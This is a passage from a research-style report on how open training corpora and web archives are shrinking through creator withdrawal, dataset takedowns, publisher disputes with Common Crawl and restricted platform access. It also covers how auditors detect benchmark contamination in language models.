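A similar release of text or code might provoke a weaker reaction than the Unsplash dataset did, for two reasons. Unsplash photographers had unusually little to lose by posting less, since the site did not pay them and they could show their work elsewhere. By contrast, a newspaper that stopped publishing would lose its readers, and a programmer who made a shared project private would lose the people who help maintain it. Photographers were also likely to know about the dataset, because Unsplash announced it on its blog and e-mailed summaries of the blog to everyone who had not unsubscribed, whereas few writers receive such notice when their pages enter a corpus.

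Two other findings may carry over better. The first is that uploads of the kind of picture Unsplash's editors feature fell by about 60%, much more than uploads in general, and new pictures became more like those already on the site. The mix changed because the more distinctive photographers cut back, while individual photographers hardly changed what they posted. If writers behave similarly, an open corpus could lose much of its best new material while its total size barely changes.

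Second, the excluded photographers' pictures were still in the larger dataset, which Unsplash gave to non-commercial researchers, but their uploads to Unsplash did not fall relative to their uploads to Instagram. They may not have noticed the research dataset, or may not have minded it. Either way, there is no sign that sharing work only with researchers drove contributors away, which is encouraging for auditors.

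Evidence about writers is harder to interpret, since many public protests do not involve publishing less. Peukert and colleagues describe a backlash against Black Inc, an Australian publisher that asked its authors to sign agreements allowing AI training on their books. The authors' anger about the terms does not mean that they stopped writing or publishing. More than 1,000 musicians protested against British copyright proposals by releasing a silent album. Connected Archives, an agency for photographers, objected to contracts with open-ended AI clauses in *An Open Letter to Cosmopolitan Germany on AI Training Rights* (2026) and insisted that its photographers license every use of a picture individually. All three groups wanted control over their work, and two of the disputes arose because they intended to keep selling it.

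Some artists left Instagram when they learned that Meta might train AI on posts there, and moved to platforms that promised not to allow such training. They may still be publishing just as much, but on sites that corpus builders are less likely to reach.

Deleted work would be more direct evidence, but it is seldom clear why something was deleted. In *Training Vision AI Models with Public Data*, Alsudais (2025) examined how much of the original material in five open research datasets of images and videos had since become unavailable on the web. He suggests that the losses could indicate opposition to AI training. They could also come from people closing accounts or tidying profiles, or from websites going out of business, all of which were common long before chatbots were trained. A count of deleted blogs or locked stories would be ambiguous in the same way.

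### When people ask a chatbot instead

Public writing can also decline even when no one objects to AI. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, has long been a useful source of explained code. Peukert and colleagues cite several studies that found fewer questions, answers and active users there after ChatGPT's release, and a drop in the quality of answers. This is probably because a programmer who gets an answer from a chatbot in seconds has no reason to post the question and wait.

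Substitution and protest are often hard to separate. Peukert and colleagues also cite a study of DeviantArt, an online art community, where contributors published 22% less after the site added an image generator. Some may have left in anger, while others may have found that their pictures attracted less attention among the generated ones. Creators on Lofter, a Chinese platform, also became less active when it introduced AI tools. After Graffiti Kingdom, another Asian platform, banned such tools, artists who stayed became more active, but those with copyright concerns became less active, although one might expect a ban to reassure them.

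The reason people stop publishing affects what could bring them back. Payment or a reliable opt-out might bring back a photographer who stopped in protest, but neither would bring back a programmer who finds a chatbot more convenient than Stack Overflow.

Asking a chatbot instead of posting a question publicly is worse for auditors than keeping work offline. A picture that a photographer keeps offline is unavailable to both open corpora and AI developers. But when a programmer asks a chatbot, only the programmer and the chatbot's developer have a record of the question and answer. If the developer trains on such conversations, its closed corpus gains the kind of material that the open web has lost.

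### Public and private code

The most complete figures for code come from GitHub. Its annual report, *Octoverse* (2025), counted 1.12 billion contributions to public repositories, 13% more than a year earlier. Contributions include saved changes to code (commits), proposed changes (pull requests), bug reports and reviews. The number of public repositories rose by about a fifth, to 395 million.

The same report found that 81.5% of contributions went to private repositories. Public work can grow even when the private share is high, so this figure alone doesn't show that programmers are hiding their code. Suppose programmers make 100 public and 300 private contributions in one year, and 113 public and 450 private ones in the next. The private share rises from 75% to 80%, while public work grows by 13%.

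GitHub attributes the private share to companies and teams, whose everyday work is private but relies on public code. Most of that work would never have been public, with or without AI. Some open projects also begin in private repositories and become public later. A retreat would mean that owners were switching public repositories to private, or that programmers who used to work in public were doing less of it. Totals for the whole site can't show whether either is happening. Private repositories grew faster than public ones, by 33% compared with 19%, so open corpora probably cover a shrinking share of all new code, though the amount they can collect may still be growing.

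GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) reported 2.5 billion public contributions in the year to the end of September 2026, more than double the previous year's total (Rojas, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, 2026). The report's general activity totals mostly combine public and private repositories (EconoTimes, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests*, 2026), so they cannot be used to update the private share.

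GitHub must have changed what it counts between the two reports, because the 2025 report gave a total of about 986 million commits, whereas the 2026 figures put the previous year's total at 12.9 billion. On the newer count, commits rose about 2.7 times, to 34.3 billion. Comparing that total with the old 986 million would wrongly suggest a 35-fold increase.

Even the reliable figures are a poor measure of how much people are writing. AI agents, programs that carry out coding tasks from a short instruction, started more than 40% of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. These are minimum figures, since GitHub can count only the agents it detects.

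If both reports count public contributions the same way, the 1.12 billion from 2025 equal about 45% of the 2.5 billion from 2026. Human public work would therefore have shrunk only if agents made more than 55% of the 2026 contributions. That seems unlikely, since agents started only 17% of pull requests as late as March, but it is possible because contributions also include commits, and agents seem to make many of those. New repositories with a configuration file for an AI agent averaged eight times as many commits as those without one.

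GitHub's figures therefore show no sign that programmers are withdrawing from public work, but they don't rule out a decline in human work that agents' output has offset. A larger archive is not necessarily more useful to an auditor who wants to know what people have recently written.

### Why some projects close

Some programmers object to AI training. A group of them sued over Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, under an American copyright law and lost in a federal appeals court in September (Constantin 2026, *GitHub Universe*). But two well-known cases that seem to show programmers withdrawing because of AI have other explanations, and one of them didn't involve any withdrawal.

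In February 2026 the developers of tldraw, a software library for collaborative drawing, posted a joke proposal to move its tests to a private repository. Tests are small programs that check whether software behaves as it should. A thorough set amounts to a detailed specification, so an AI agent can write a new version of the software and keep correcting it until every test passes. Willison (2026), in *tldraw issue*, at first reported the move as real and linked it to a project in which the internet company Cloudflare had used AI to rework Next.js, a popular web framework, in a week. He corrected this after learning that the proposal was a joke. The proposal's author explained that moving the tests would slow the team down. tldraw was also not fully open source, since its licence requires businesses to pay for using it in finished products.

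The joke reflects a real worry about cloning. Owners with that worry have reason to hide their tests from anyone who might use an agent to copy the program from them, whether or not AI companies train on the code. If many projects did so, auditors would lose a particularly useful kind of code, because tests record what a program should do and are an obvious source of questions for coding exams.

Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, closed its code after five years of publishing it. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* (Pumfleet), the company gives security as its only reason, because attackers can now use AI to search public code systematically for flaws. Closing the code may also protect the company from imitators, a motive the announcement does not mention. Cal.com still publishes a version called Cal.diy under a permissive licence, but the code that runs its own service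 has changed a great deal, including the parts that handle logins and customer data. Neither open archives nor AI companies can collect that code from the public web.

Other projects remain public but accept less work from strangers. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examines 294 widely used projects, with more than 2 million pull requests and bug reports. The number of pull requests rose in 2025, while the share that maintainers accepted fell. For people who contributed only once, the acceptance rate was 18% below the level projected from earlier trends. The researchers blame a flood of plausible but poor AI-written contributions, and the maintainers they interviewed describe the same problem. However, the model compares 2025 with earlier years, so its results would also reflect anything else that changed that year.

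Some maintainers have responded by accepting changes only from people they invite. The maintainers of cURL, a tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws in January 2026, after the share of valid reports had fallen to about 5%. These measures leave existing code public. Rejected pull requests also leave no gap in The Stack v2, which contains only main branches and therefore only accepted changes. But a project that turns newcomers away may eventually have nobody left to maintain it.

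## Datasets and web archives removed or relicensed

Blocked crawlers and unpublished work reduce the supply of new material. Rights holders can also shrink existing datasets and archives by asking their hosts to delete material. Since 2023, hosts have withdrawn several collections of books and news. American publishers now want Common Crawl, the source of most open corpora, to remove their articles too.

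### Books, pictures and news

| Material | What happened | Ground | Can outsiders still get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books3, part of the Pile | The host removed it in 2023 at the demand of the Danish Rights Alliance | Copyright | Only as unofficial copies |
| RedPajama's books | The book section closed because it included Books3 | Copyright | Only the out-of-copyright books, from their original source |
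| LAION-5B | Its makers withdrew it in December 2023 | Links to illegal images | Yes, in a cleaned version |
| Finnish news agency archive | The licence for the full text ended in February 2025 | Change of licence | Not under the old licence |
| Dutch books, news and subtitles | The supplier removed it at the demand of BREIN, a Dutch copyright group | Copyright | No official copy |

Books3 contained the text of nearly 200,000 books, which a programmer had taken from a pirate site. EleutherAI, an open research group, included it in the Pile, a 22-part corpus it used to train its Pythia models. Copies still circulate on file-sharing networks, but a university researcher can hardly share one with a reviewer. Versions of the Pile without the books are easier to find. They are enough to study how Pythia learned from web pages or code, but not to check whether it memorised a novel from Books3.

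The complaint about Books3 also affected datasets that reused it. RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's first Llama model, had a book section that combined Books3 with old books from Project Gutenberg, a free library of works mostly out of copyright. The whole section became unavailable, including the Gutenberg books, although anyone can collect those again.

LAION-5B is a list of web addresses and captions for more than five billion pictures. The German non-profit LAION withdrew it after Stanford researchers found links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. In August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed. Removing these links was necessary and affected only a tiny share of the dataset, but researchers had no official copy to examine for eight months.

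*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) describes a further weakness of lists of addresses, which some developers publish instead of the data to avoid legal trouble or the cost of storage. The content at an address can change or disappear, and its owner can change the licence. The paper gives the Finnish news corpora as an example of a changed licence. A rights holder can stop sharing its text in this way without anyone alleging infringement, and later researchers then can't get the data that earlier ones had.

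In the Dutch case, BREIN went further and forced models offline as well as data. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the dataset held illegal copies of tens of thousands of books, millions of lines from news sites, and film subtitles from illegal sources. In January 2025 BREIN forced the withdrawal of GEITje-7B, a Dutch language model trained on the dataset, and soon afterwards that of a second Dutch model.

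GEITje's maker had openly named the dataset, but most commercial developers do not name theirs. Digital Watch's *Dutch copyright group shuts down AI training dataset* reports that BREIN's director admitted it was hard to tell whether AI companies had used the same data. Copyright enforcement therefore tends to fall first on people who disclose their sources. Zingg and colleagues argue that developers of open models increase their legal risk by publishing training data, because anyone can search it for protected work. They say legal uncertainty has already reduced the amount of open training data.

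### What happened to earlier removal requests

Common Crawl's archive is far larger than any of these datasets, and publishers have been trying to have their work removed from it for more than three years. According to PPC Land (2026), *The New York Times* requested removal in July 2023 and the Danish Rights Alliance did so in July 2024. In December 2024, Common Crawl's lawyer told the Danish group that about half of the group's content had been removed.

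In November 2025, *The Atlantic* published an investigation by the journalist Alex Reisner, who found articles from both still in the archive. The content files he examined showed no changes since 2016. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* reports that he also found Common Crawl's public search tool giving wrong results. A search for nytimes.com in any crawl from 2013 to 2022 returned "no captures", although most of those crawls contained articles from the site. Searches for more than 1,000 other domains gave similarly wrong results for several crawls. At least one publisher had used the tool and concluded that its work was no longer in the archive.

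Common Crawl's executive director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025). He denied lying to publishers and said the organisation cannot edit its archive files after publication "without breaking their integrity". Instead, it leaves the publisher's addresses out of later crawls and hides the old copies from its public tools and indices. He wrote that the search tool was for finding pages and could not be used to confirm whether every address had been removed.

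Skrenta's explanation is hard to reconcile with the lawyer's figure of one half, unless "removed" sometimes meant "hidden". The same doubt applies to BREIN's success, because BREIN announced in November 2025 that Common Crawl had made two million Dutch newspaper articles "inaccessible", which could mean either deleted or hidden.

If Common Crawl hides an article instead of deleting it, a company that downloads the entire archive still receives the article and can train on it. An auditor who lacks the storage for the full archive and looks up individual sites will find nothing, and may wrongly conclude that the site was not in the training data of models that used Common Crawl. Deletion would at least put everyone who downloads the archive afterwards in the same position.

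### Why deletion is slow

Common Crawl packs pages from many websites into large files in the WARC format, which libraries also use. An index records which file holds each page, where the page starts and how long it is, so users can fetch one page without downloading the whole file.

To remove a publisher's pages, Common Crawl would have to rewrite every file that contains them and correct the index, across more than 100 releases. The index records the byte at which each page starts, so cutting one page makes the entries for later pages in the same file wrong. For example, if the first two pages in a file are 30,000 and 20,000 bytes long, the third starts at byte 50,000. Cutting the second page moves the third to byte 30,000, but its index entry still points to byte 50,000.

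It could instead overwrite the second page with 20,000 bytes of filler. The third page would stay where it was, but the file would no longer match the copies that researchers had already downloaded or any record they had made of its contents.

Deletion is therefore expensive but possible. Critics point out that Common Crawl reserves the right in its terms of use to remove any content at any time. Skrenta bases his case on his team's small size, the many petabytes in the archive (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes), and the value of files that never change. Publishers reply that an organisation that copies billions of pages without asking should have planned for objections.

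### The publishers' letters of 2026

The dispute grew in April 2026, when the News/Media Alliance, an American trade body for newspapers and magazines, wrote to Skrenta. In News/Media Alliance's *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026), its president complained that some members had asked for removal more than two and a half years earlier, without result. The Alliance asked Common Crawl to:

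- remove a publisher's past content swiftly on request;
- state publicly that it does not own the content and cannot authorise its use;
- ban the use of its archive for AI in its terms of use;
- warn users of its opt-out registry, a public list of publishers that have refused, that using their work without permission breaks those terms.

The letter came with a long list of sites to add to the registry. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that 20 publishers were behind the request, including CNN, NBC and USA Today. Many of the sites belong to small-town papers in states such as Kansas and Mississippi. The list also includes reference and hobby sites, such as Investopedia, Serious Eats and the fan encyclopaedias on Fandom, which have the kind of explanatory pages that corpus builders like to keep.

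A ban on AI use would affect auditors even if every page stayed in the archive. The Alliance proposed no exception for research. Its literal wording could cover training a fully open model such as Olmo 3, and perhaps searching the archive for leaked test questions. Its complaints are about commercial developers, so the Alliance might well accept an exception, but Common Crawl would have to negotiate one.

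In June, a second trade body, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter through its lawyer. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reports that the group demanded that Common Crawl immediately stop copying, keeping and sharing its members' protected content and remove the existing copies. The group also alleged that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed that it was complying with removal requests, and only much later said that the technical work cost too much. The lawyers are considering whether such assurances amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation.

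Skrenta says that CCBot does not log in to websites or go behind paywalls, while PPC Land reports that the crawler collects paywalled articles because it never runs the code that checks for a subscription. Both descriptions can be accurate, because some news sites send the full article to every visitor and use a script in the browser to hide it from nonsubscribers. A crawler that doesn't run the script saves the whole text without logging in.

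Skrenta declined to comment on Digital Content Next's letter. In *Q2 2026 Update*, a message to users that month, Skrenta (2026) described work on the opt-out registry and on new standards for website owners' preferences, but mentioned neither letter. No post title on Common Crawl's blog up to November refers to the letters, and the monthly releases have continued. So far, the letters have had a clearer effect on future crawling than on the existing archive. The registry is growing, and Tobitt counts more than 900 news websites under the Alliance's entry alone, all of which have asked Common Crawl not to crawl them in future.

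### The rights holders' case

Publishers have good reasons to object. News costs money to produce, and the Alliance argues that its members depend on selling it. A developer that can download years of articles for free has less reason to pay for a licence, and may use the articles to build a product that answers readers' questions in place of the newspaper. A publisher that lets scholars use its pages in Common Crawl also has to let AI companies use them.

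An opt-out is only a partial answer. Digital Content Next objects that copyright law requires permission before copying, whereas Common Crawl expects owners to discover the copying and then object. Writers whose books were in Books3 had even less control, because they had not put those books on the web.

The Alliance is also suspicious of Common Crawl's funding. It calculated from tax filings that donors with close ties to AI companies or data brokers gave more than 60% of the donations Common Crawl received in 2024. Skrenta answers that AI companies' gifts cover only a small fraction of Common Crawl's operating needs and that no donor controls what it collects or removes. The figures measure different things, and neither proves that donors influenced how Common Crawl handled removal requests.

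The law remains unsettled. Common Crawl (2024) asked the British government for clear copyright exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. BREIN wants courts to confirm that training on protected work without permission is infringement. heise online's *ChatGPT and Copilot* reports that publishers of almost 400 news sites have sued OpenAI and Microsoft in the United States. But according to PPC Land, a 2024 ruling went against the news site Raw Story because it could not show a specific harm from having its articles in training data.

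Removing old articles would not take them out of models already trained on them or copies companies have already downloaded, so established developers would lose little. It would protect publishers' market for licences by stopping newcomers from getting the articles free, but auditors who rely on the public copy would lose a lot.

Deleting news articles from Common Crawl would not cut off every commercial source of them either. In November, *The New York Times* and three other papers sued Brave, which makes a browser and a search engine, accusing it of bypassing paywalls and selling scraped articles to AI companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave*). If the accusation is true, AI companies have been buying news text from a company whose collection outsiders cannot download and search.

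The Mozilla Foundation has suggested that Common Crawl could require AI developers to disclose when they have used its data. Publishers would then know whom to approach for payment, and auditors would have better grounds for treating the archive as evidence of what a particular model was trained on.

### Local news and the Internet Archive

The Internet Archive is a non-profit whose Wayback Machine shows how web pages looked on past dates. News publishers have begun to block it because they fear that AI companies will take their articles from it. By May 2026, more than 340 local news sites in the United States were limiting its access (Deck and Tameez, 2026, *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*).

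In all, 382 sites have robots.txt files that name a crawler belonging, or appearing to belong, to the Internet Archive, over 50% more than in January, according to heise online's *Fighting AI training*. They include *The New York Times*, *El País* and *Le Monde*. The Archive announced in 2017 that it would no longer always obey robots.txt, but it seems to be obeying these recent refusals.

A few companies account for most of the change. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* names five of the country's seven largest owners of local papers: USA Today Co., McClatchy, Advance Local, MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing. One decision by such a company can stop the Archive from preserving news from dozens of towns.

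The evidence that AI companies use the Archive in this way is thin. No publisher had confirmed a case to Deck and Tameez, and the Archive restricts bulk downloads and works with Cloudflare to watch for bots. But publishers can't easily see who reads their pages on the Archive, and blocking AI crawlers from their own sites is of limited use if the crawlers can get copies there. A data editor quoted by Nieman Lab, the journalism research group that published the count, called the blocks both terrible and "rational".

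The Archive is more useful to auditors than Common Crawl as a record of dates, though less useful as a source of bulk text. If a model answers a test question correctly and its developer says that training data collection ended in March, a dated copy can show whether the answer was already online in February. Researchers also rely on the Archive to study sites' refusal of crawlers, as Longpre and colleagues did. As more sites block the Archive, later studies of this kind will have gaps, with the largest among the news sites that refuse most.

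Local journalists are also losing a tool they use in their work. More than 200 signed a petition supporting the Archive, including an editor in New York State who relies on it for articles from local papers that have closed. The Archive is helping to train 300 newsrooms in digital preservation by the end of 2027. These newsrooms may save the articles in their own archives, but an auditor would then have to ask each one for access.

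### Opt-outs from code datasets

When a programmer opts out of The Stack, BigCode leaves the repository out of the next release, and the terms of use require everyone who has downloaded the dataset to move to the latest usable version. This gives programmers more control than robots.txt gives website owners, because the terms also apply to copies that other people already have. However, BigCode has no practical way to check that users delete their old files.

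BigCode trained StarCoder 2 on one version of The Stack v2 and later published another without the repositories whose owners had opted out in the meantime. An auditor who follows the dataset's terms must use the newer version, which differs slightly from the training data. Few programmers have opted out, so overall statistics will barely change. But someone who asks whether StarCoder 2 copied code from a particular repository is quite likely to be asking on behalf of an owner who objected, and those owners' repositories are the most likely to be missing.

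If an old list of the file identifiers that BigCode publishes survives, an auditor can use it to establish that a file was in the training data, even when the file's text is no longer available. Checking whether the model repeats the code still requires the text.

### New terms at Stack Overflow and Reddit

Stack Overflow changed access to its data without deleting anything. For years, the company released regular copies of all its public questions and answers through the Internet Archive, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. In 2024 it moved the copies to its own site, where users now have to log in and agree not to use the download to train a large language model.

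An auditor can still search Stack Overflow posts for leaked coding questions. But the download terms forbid using the posts to train a fully open model, even though the licence on the posts allows it. Stack Overflow has agreements to supply its data to Google and OpenAI. Fully open models, which outsiders can examine most thoroughly, may therefore end up with older programming advice than closed ones.

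In 2023 Reddit, a large discussion site, began to charge heavy users of its data service and cut off Pushshift, an independent archive that social scientists had used to search years of posts. It later restored Pushshift, but only for volunteer forum moderators. Academics can apply to Reddit's own research programme, so the company decides who may study its data. Reddit has also sold Google and OpenAI access to its data, and it blocks the Wayback Machine.

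Old copies of the Pushshift archive still circulate, so research on posts from before 2023 continues. Independent researchers need Reddit's permission to use newer posts, while two of the biggest AI developers have access by contract.

### Text that outsiders cannot search

Paid licences let a developer train on text that its owner withholds from everyone else, though the licences themselves remove nothing from the public web. In May 2024, News Corp agreed to let OpenAI use current and archived articles from *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Times* and several of its other papers. *The Journal* reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years. News Corp is also among the publishers that have sent Common Crawl a legal opt-out request.

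An article in *The Journal* can now be in OpenAI's training data without being in any open corpus. An auditor with a subscription can read the article but can't download the whole archive or find out which parts OpenAI used.

Licences leave some evidence for auditors. They know from the public announcement that OpenAI had access to News Corp's articles, which is more than they know about most training data. The contract could also give independent researchers the right to search the licensed text, but neither company has an obvious reason to pay for that access.

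Fully open developers can't easily make the same deals. Zingg and colleagues note that owners of proprietary text are unlikely to let a developer publish it, even though such text improves models. Some developers who favour openness have responded by releasing most of their training data and holding back the rest. Outsiders can search the released data, but failing to find a passage there no longer proves that the model never saw it.

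### Why private copies are not enough

Researchers who downloaded a dataset before its removal can often continue their own work, but researchers without a copy can no longer check that work. Suppose one team searches a corpus for 1,000 test questions and finds 80. The host then removes some books, and a second team finds only 65 of the questions in what remains. Without the original corpus, the second team can't tell whether the other 15 were in the deleted books or its own search missed them.

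The first team could repeat the search on its private copy and report the result, but readers would have to trust it. The team may not be allowed to share the copy or be able to prove that it is complete. Every later check would depend on the goodwill of whoever downloaded the files in time, which favours large, established laboratories over newcomers.

A published list of hashes would reduce the problem. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and in practice any change to the text produces a different code. If the original release included a hash for every document, the second team could see which documents had disappeared. The first team could then count how many of its 80 matches came from those documents. If 15 did, the two results agree. The hashes reveal almost nothing about the books' contents, so a host could keep the list online after a takedown.

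Hashes can show what a dataset contained, but an auditor with a new question needs the text itself. Hashes also can't prove that a developer trained a model on that dataset. Zingg and colleagues explain that training the same model twice on the same data usually gives different weights, so even an expensive repetition of the full training would not prove it. Auditors can repeat part of the training and check whether the result is close to the developer's, but they need the original text to do that.

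## Checking whether a model has seen the test

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models. An auditor can check whether a model has already seen a benchmark by searching the model's training corpus for the questions. For a closed model, the auditor has to search an open corpus instead, which may lack the page that contained the leaked questions.

### Searching for shared runs of words

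Most direct checks look for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which introduces an open corpus, describes a typical procedure using runs of 13 words. The team converted all test questions to lower case, removed very common words and split the remaining text into overlapping runs. They discarded exam instructions and other stock phrases, along with any run that also appeared in the benchmark's own training questions. Then they searched the corpus for the remaining runs.

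The auditor also has to decide how much overlap counts as a leak. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) took the 50-character run starting at each word of a question and calculated the share of these runs that appeared in a corpus. They classed a question as clean if the share was below 20%, dirty if at least 80%, and suspicious in between.

For example, a chemistry test might ask, "How many grams of salt remain when two litres of seawater evaporate?" The question has 12 words, and therefore eight overlapping runs of five words. The result depends on which version of it is in the corpus:

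| Text in the corpus | Runs found | Share | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question | 8 of 8 | 100% | Dirty |
| The same question with "three litres" | 3 of 8 | 37.5% | Suspicious |
| "Two litres of seawater dry out. What mass of salt is left behind?" | 0 of 8 | 0% | Clean |
| A German translation | 0 of 8 | 0% | Clean |

Changing "two" to "three" breaks the five runs that contain that word. The reworded version shares only four words in a row with the original, so the search finds nothing. But a model that learned the answer from the reworded or German version would still have an unfair advantage.

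The length of the runs also matters. A search for 13-word runs could not check this question, which has only 12 words. Shorter runs catch more leaks but also match ordinary phrases. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), which describes an Armenian language model, compared 50 science questions with the model's training text. No question shared eight words in a row with the text, but 15 shared five. The question with the most overlap matched on only 5.9% of its five-word runs, so the matches were probably common scientific phrases.

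The last step is to compare the model's scores on the matched questions and the clean ones. If 60 of a test's 200 questions match the corpus, and a model answers 54 of those and 98 of the other 140 correctly, it scores 90% on the matched questions, 70% on the clean ones and 76% overall. The clean score is the better estimate of its ability, unless the matched questions were easier to begin with, which can happen if they are shorter. In *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026), the translations that matched the training data averaged 4.1 words, while the clean ones averaged 5.8. One way to check is to score an older model that cannot have seen the questions. If it also does better on the matched ones, they are probably easier.

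The effect of overlap between test and training data on scores varies widely. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that 175 of 450 logic questions shared a 13-gram with the training data, because the researchers had drawn both from the same pool. Removing those questions changed scores by 0.7 to 22.2 percentage points, depending on the version of the model.

With a complete corpus, researchers can also retrain the model without leaked test questions. In an experiment described in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), researchers removed every entry that shared a 13-gram with a test, 0.13% of 630 million entries, and retrained their models from scratch. The improvement they were studying remained, so leaked questions could not explain it.

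### Rewording and translation

*Excess Separability* (2026) cites evidence that reworded test questions raise scores while escaping n-gram searches. For translated tests, an auditor can at least search in both languages. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* did this because the training data included the English originals of translated questions.

Another option is to search by meaning. Software converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and looks for pairs with similar embeddings. *IronLLM* (2026) combines this with n-grams, and counts a pair as a leak only if both texts also ask for the same thing. But the team searched by meaning only in the fine-tuning data, and relied on n-grams for the main training corpus.

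An ordinary web search can also find near matches. In *BenchMarker* (2026), web search identified leaked multiple-choice questions more accurately than an exact search of open corpora. The comparison favoured web search because it tested whether a question was online, not whether a corpus contained it. A search engine also covers only the present web, so it would miss a page that its owner deleted after a developer copied it.

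### What a partial corpus costs

An open corpus that holds only part of a model's training text can still reveal a leak if the question appeared on several pages. Let c be the fraction of the training text that the open corpus holds, and m the number of pages through which the question leaked. If each page has the same independent chance c of being in the open corpus, the chance that all of them are missing is (1 - c) multiplied by itself m times. So:

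```
chance of finding at least one page = 1 - (1 - c)^m
```

| Share of training text in the open corpus | One page | Two pages | Three pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 70% | 91% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 30% | 30% | 51% | 66% |

Questions from famous benchmarks often appear on many pages. Xu and colleagues traced leaks to online quizzes, blogs, research papers and other benchmarks that had reused the questions. A gap in the corpus does less harm to a search for these questions than to a search for one that was only ever on one teacher's website.

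The formula overestimates the auditor's chances, because pages do not go missing independently. Three local newspapers that print the same quiz may belong to one company, which blocks CCBot on all its sites at once. The three pages then count as one, so the auditor's chance of finding the quiz in a 70% corpus is 70% instead of 97%. If half of all leaked questions were on pages like these and half were on three unrelated sites, the auditor would find about 84% of them.

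Losses also cluster by subject. A corpus that holds 95% of school exercises and 45% of news could average 70% coverage, but its chance of containing at least one of three independent news pages would be only 83%. An auditor of a closed model also can't calculate the true chance, since c and m are both unknown.

Xu and colleagues show how much the choice of corpus matters. They searched for the same questions in DCLM-baseline, a corpus selected from about a decade of crawls, and in two consecutive Common Crawl releases from early 2025. The table gives the share of dirty entries in each.

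| Benchmark | DCLM-baseline | First 2025 release | Second 2025 release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading) | 40.1% | 2.7% | 33.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 27.7% | 13.5% | 9.0% |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 15.6% | 14.6% | 30.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.2% | 5.5% | 0.8% |

The two releases were similar in size, but someone with only the first would have found 27 dirty entries out of 1,000 in SQuAD, while someone with the second would have found 330. The researchers did not link these differences to websites' refusals. Common Crawl normally copies only part of each site, which could produce the differences, and refusals add to this existing problem for auditors.

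### Why no match does not clear a closed model

Finding no match is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 questions leaked into a closed model's training data, and that searching an open corpus reveals 70% of leaks. The auditor finds 210 leaked questions and misses 90, so about 11% of the 790 questions with no match leaked. If the search revealed 97% of leaks, only about 1% of the unmatched questions would have leaked.

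A match does not prove that a model saw the test either, since the developer may have removed the test questions before training. Some benchmarks carry a canary string, a unique marker that makes them easy to find and filter out. A matching page may also contain the question without the answer, as was the case for 30.2% of the dirty entries in the first of the two 2025 releases. Developers could resolve this by reporting the overlap between tests and training data, but none of the 41 model entries that Ul Islam and Zaman examined met their criterion for reporting it.

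Searching even a large corpus can miss leaked answers if it is the wrong kind of corpus. SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from a public Python project, asks for a fix, and grades it with the project's own tests. When Xu and colleagues searched web corpora for 500 of these reports, they classed at most one as contaminated. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) searched for the fixes instead, using the code corpus The Stack v2. It contained about 70% of the fixes from six bug-fixing benchmarks, including the best-known version of SWE-bench. An auditor who searched only web pages would have wrongly concluded that the answers had not leaked.

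### Signs of memory in a model's answers

Without the training data, an auditor can look for signs that a model has memorised a test. One method checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in other orders, which should not happen if the test was absent from its training data. Five questions can be arranged in 120 orders, so the published one has a 1 in 120 chance of ranking first by luck. *Excess Separability* describes this as the most statistically careful method of its type, but it detects only a leak of the test as a file, and misses reworded questions and questions that leaked one at a time. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, which many closed models do not provide.

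A simpler method is to ask the model to recite the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers had checked by hand. GPT-5 questioned three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given little more than the task's ID. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have given them away, so a second model checked the strongest cases to see whether it had. The experiment shows that test material leaked into the models' training data, but not how often.

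In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), human experts revealed each bug report to a model piece by piece and noted when the model supplied details they had not yet shown it. Every model they tested showed clear signs of memory on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%.

These signs can produce both false positives and false negatives. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models named file paths correctly up to 76% of the time for code from their training data, and up to 53% for other code, so good guesses can look like memory. A model may also remember how a fix works but write it differently. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that AI agents' successful solutions differed too much from the originals to have been recited, but its researchers caution that this does not rule out contamination.

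Wu and colleagues first asked a model to complete code fragments from a project containing rare names that could not be inferred from the surrounding code. A model that completed many more fragments correctly than expected by chance had probably trained on the project. They then checked whether the fix was still in the project's public code at the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends.

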